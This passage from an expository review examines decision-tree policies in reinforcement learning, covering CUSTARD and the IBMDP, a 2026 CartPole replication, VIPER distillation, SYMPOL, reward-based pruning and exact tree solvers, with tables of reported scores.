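Topin and colleagues designed PotholeWorld so that pruning the best large tree does not produce the best small one. The large tree has no leaf that chooses the first lane, and removing nodes can't add one. The task therefore fairly demonstrates that imitation can fail, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens. Its structure is still plausible, because a controller that can make only a few tests may need a cautious default action that a better-informed controller never uses.

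### The CartPole experiment in 2026

In an appendix, Kohler and colleagues report rerunning the CartPole comparison with the DQN and PPO versions of CUSTARD. They tried two numbers of thresholds, two values of ζ and three ways of handling depth, along with several network and exploration settings. They trained each of the 48 DQN and 24 PPO combinations 20 times, for 1,440 runs in all. For comparison, they distilled trees of depth 2 from ordinary DQN and PPO experts.

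| Method | Average in 2021 | Best average in 2026 | Best single tree in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD, DQN | 198.72 | 53 | 160 |
| CUSTARD, PPO | 199.32 | 139 | 175 |
| VIPER, DQN expert | 200.00 | not listed | 200 |

With the 2021 values of three thresholds and ζ = −0.01, the best reported averages are 24 for DQN and 119 for PPO. Results also varied widely between runs. Some trees were good, but the most frequent tree for each algorithm was trivial. It repeated the same push or the same test forever and scored about 10.

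The distilled trees were nearly identical from run to run. A typical one only tests whether the pole's angular velocity is above a number close to zero, pushes in the direction of rotation, and scores about 185. The best VIPER tree pushes right if the angular velocity is above 0.539 and otherwise pushes towards the side the pole is leaning to. It scores a perfect 200. Training CUSTARD 20 times and keeping the best tree would still have given a lower score than a typical distilled tree.

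The gap between these averages and those of 2021 is too large to be chance, and nobody has explained it. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could matter:

- The depth limits may have differed. Removing the tests from the available actions, as Topin and colleagues suggested, rules out endless testing, one of the common failures. The penalties and early termination used in 2026 do not.
- Topin and colleagues used the PPO implementation in the Stable Baselines library, and Kohler and colleagues used its successor, Stable-Baselines3. The two have different default settings, including the strength of the entropy bonus, which keeps a policy exploring.
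- The DQN version used the library's DQN instead of the custom dueling network of 2021. It also had a much smaller training budget, if the 2021 appendix really means episodes and not steps.

The DQN result is also hard to interpret because Kohler and colleagues found that their DQN had difficulty learning CartPole in every setting, including the original problem without any tests. The PPO result is stronger evidence against the method. Ordinary PPO quickly reached a return of 200 both on CartPole and on an IBMDP with the full state visible, so performance dropped only when the policy had to act on the feature bounds alone.

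The journal notes that the appendices may not have been peer reviewed, and Kohler and colleagues had not yet released the code for this experiment when they published it. They also did not rerun episodic control, the version with the best results in 2021.

### The advice to use other methods

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability looks like a bad research direction. They recommend focusing on imitation learning or on trees with a fixed shape and trainable parameters. Methods that train such trees on the task's reward are also direct methods, so Kohler and colleagues are advising against the IBMDP, not against direct learning in general.

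The evidence for the advice is narrow. It comes from a four-cell grid and CartPole, the only 2021 task on which CUSTARD had shown no advantage over VIPER. The 2026 experiments did not include PrereqWorld, where CUSTARD had produced smaller trees, or PotholeWorld, where it had earned higher rewards. Kohler and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to benchmark the approach properly since its introduction. If they are right, those gains still rest on a single paper and have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

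Distillation is still a reasonable choice for someone who needs a tree now. On CartPole, it gives a reliable result in a few minutes, while CUSTARD needs careful tuning and many runs. CUSTARD's gains, which have not been repeated, matter more to a researcher deciding whether to try the idea again, because they come from tasks where imitation has a known weakness.

### Why later benchmarks leave the method out

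One reason is the mistaken belief that the method needs a known model, which Kohler and colleagues attribute to Geoffrey Laforest and colleagues (2025) and to Vos and Verwer. The program that runs the IBMDP carries out a test by comparing a feature's current value with a threshold and updating one bound. It carries out a base action by passing the action to the original environment and observing the result. Neither step requires transition probabilities.

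The modified targets require the true state during training, but a simulator can supply it without revealing its transition probabilities. In the 2021 comparison, one of VIPER's experts did depend on a known model.

Marton and colleagues argue that an IBMDP is harder to learn than its base MDP, which can restrict the approach to very simple tasks. They cite earlier work for this and did not test an IBMDP themselves. The argument is plausible, given the longer episodes and the hidden state, but the published control experiments all use small tasks, so it hasn't been tested on large ones.

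Xiong and colleagues call the IBMDP an innovative idea whose results depend on the training procedure. They compared their own method only with Vos and Verwer's exact solver. Both methods need a known model and search for the best tree of a fixed depth.

Incomplete records also make a fair comparison difficult. Kohler and colleagues had to guess which activation functions the 2021 networks used and how the depth limit worked. Anyone adding CUSTARD to a benchmark would have to make the same guesses, and the wide spread of scores in Kohler and colleagues' CartPole runs suggests that these choices affect the result.

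### What current trees achieve

Since 2021, methods that train a tree directly without an IBMDP have become competitive with distillation. Marton and colleagues tested SYMPOL, which trains hard trees with PPO, on five control tasks. They compared it with a neural network and with trees of depth 5 and 8 distilled from that network. Each score is an average over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs, and higher is better.

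| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (500 steps) | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed, compared with 60.3 for distilled trees of depth 5 and 291.6 for those of depth 8. SYMPOL had clearly higher returns than distillation on LunarLander and Pendulum, and similar returns on Acrobot and MountainCar. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, the neural network scored about 300 points more than SYMPOL, which shows the limits of small trees.

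On grid-world puzzles, the results depended on the task. On the larger version of a puzzle with a lava barrier, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the distilled trees scored 0.458 and 0.799. On another puzzle, the distilled trees scored slightly higher, at 0.952 and 0.954, than SYMPOL at 0.939. Marton and colleagues think distillation is easier when a task has simple dynamics and no randomness.

The distillation baseline in the iterative bounding MDP paper is a simplified form of VIPER. The paper reports that VIPER itself performs similarly when the trees are small, so the simplification probably did not determine the outcome.

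Larger distilled trees can do much better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a preprint under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On CartPole the tree scored 488 against the network's 500, and on a swimming robot both scored 355. The tree scored 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot, and 5,023 against 8,898 on a running robot. On LunarLander the tree scored 233 against the network's 149, and Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted.

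They then pruned the trees by removing the nodes that the policy visits least, rerunning the policy after each change and rejecting the change if the reward fell too far. On CartPole, this reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance. On LunarLander with continuous actions, a tree with 32 leaves scored 206, compared with 236.5 for the full tree with 1,024 leaves. These scores are noisy, with standard deviations of about 90 or more, and some intermediate trees with over 100 leaves did worse than the one with 32.

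Pruning by reward fixes some of the problems with imitation. For example, it could remove the unnecessary "left" leaf from the five-node grid tree without lowering the reward, but it could not solve PotholeWorld, because the best small tree there uses an action that is missing from the large tree.

The 32-leaf tree has 63 nodes, not many more than SYMPOL's average of 50.5, yet SYMPOL scored −57 on LunarLander. The two scores come from different versions of the task. Marton and colleagues also note that the distillation method that Ringer and Tokic later adopted lets a node combine several features, which would make each node harder to read. The comparison doesn't show which approach gives the better small tree, but it suggests that a baseline of unpruned, fixed-depth trees understates what distillation can do.

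For problems with a known model, exact solvers now handle several thousand states. Xiong and colleagues computed trees of depth 3 for nine problems with up to 7,958 states, with an hour of computing time for each. Their solver alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best replacement. On a network-protocol problem with 4,093 states, it reached a normalised return of 0.64 when started from a solution that an older solver had found in five minutes, and about −0.01 without that starting point. The older solver reached 0.05 in an hour.

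They prove that the method converges to the optimum if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy. The guarantee therefore does not cover the case that motivates direct learning, where a small tree cannot earn the optimal reward and the goal is to lose as little as possible. The IBMDP addresses that case without needing a model, but none of these newer studies ran it on their tasks.
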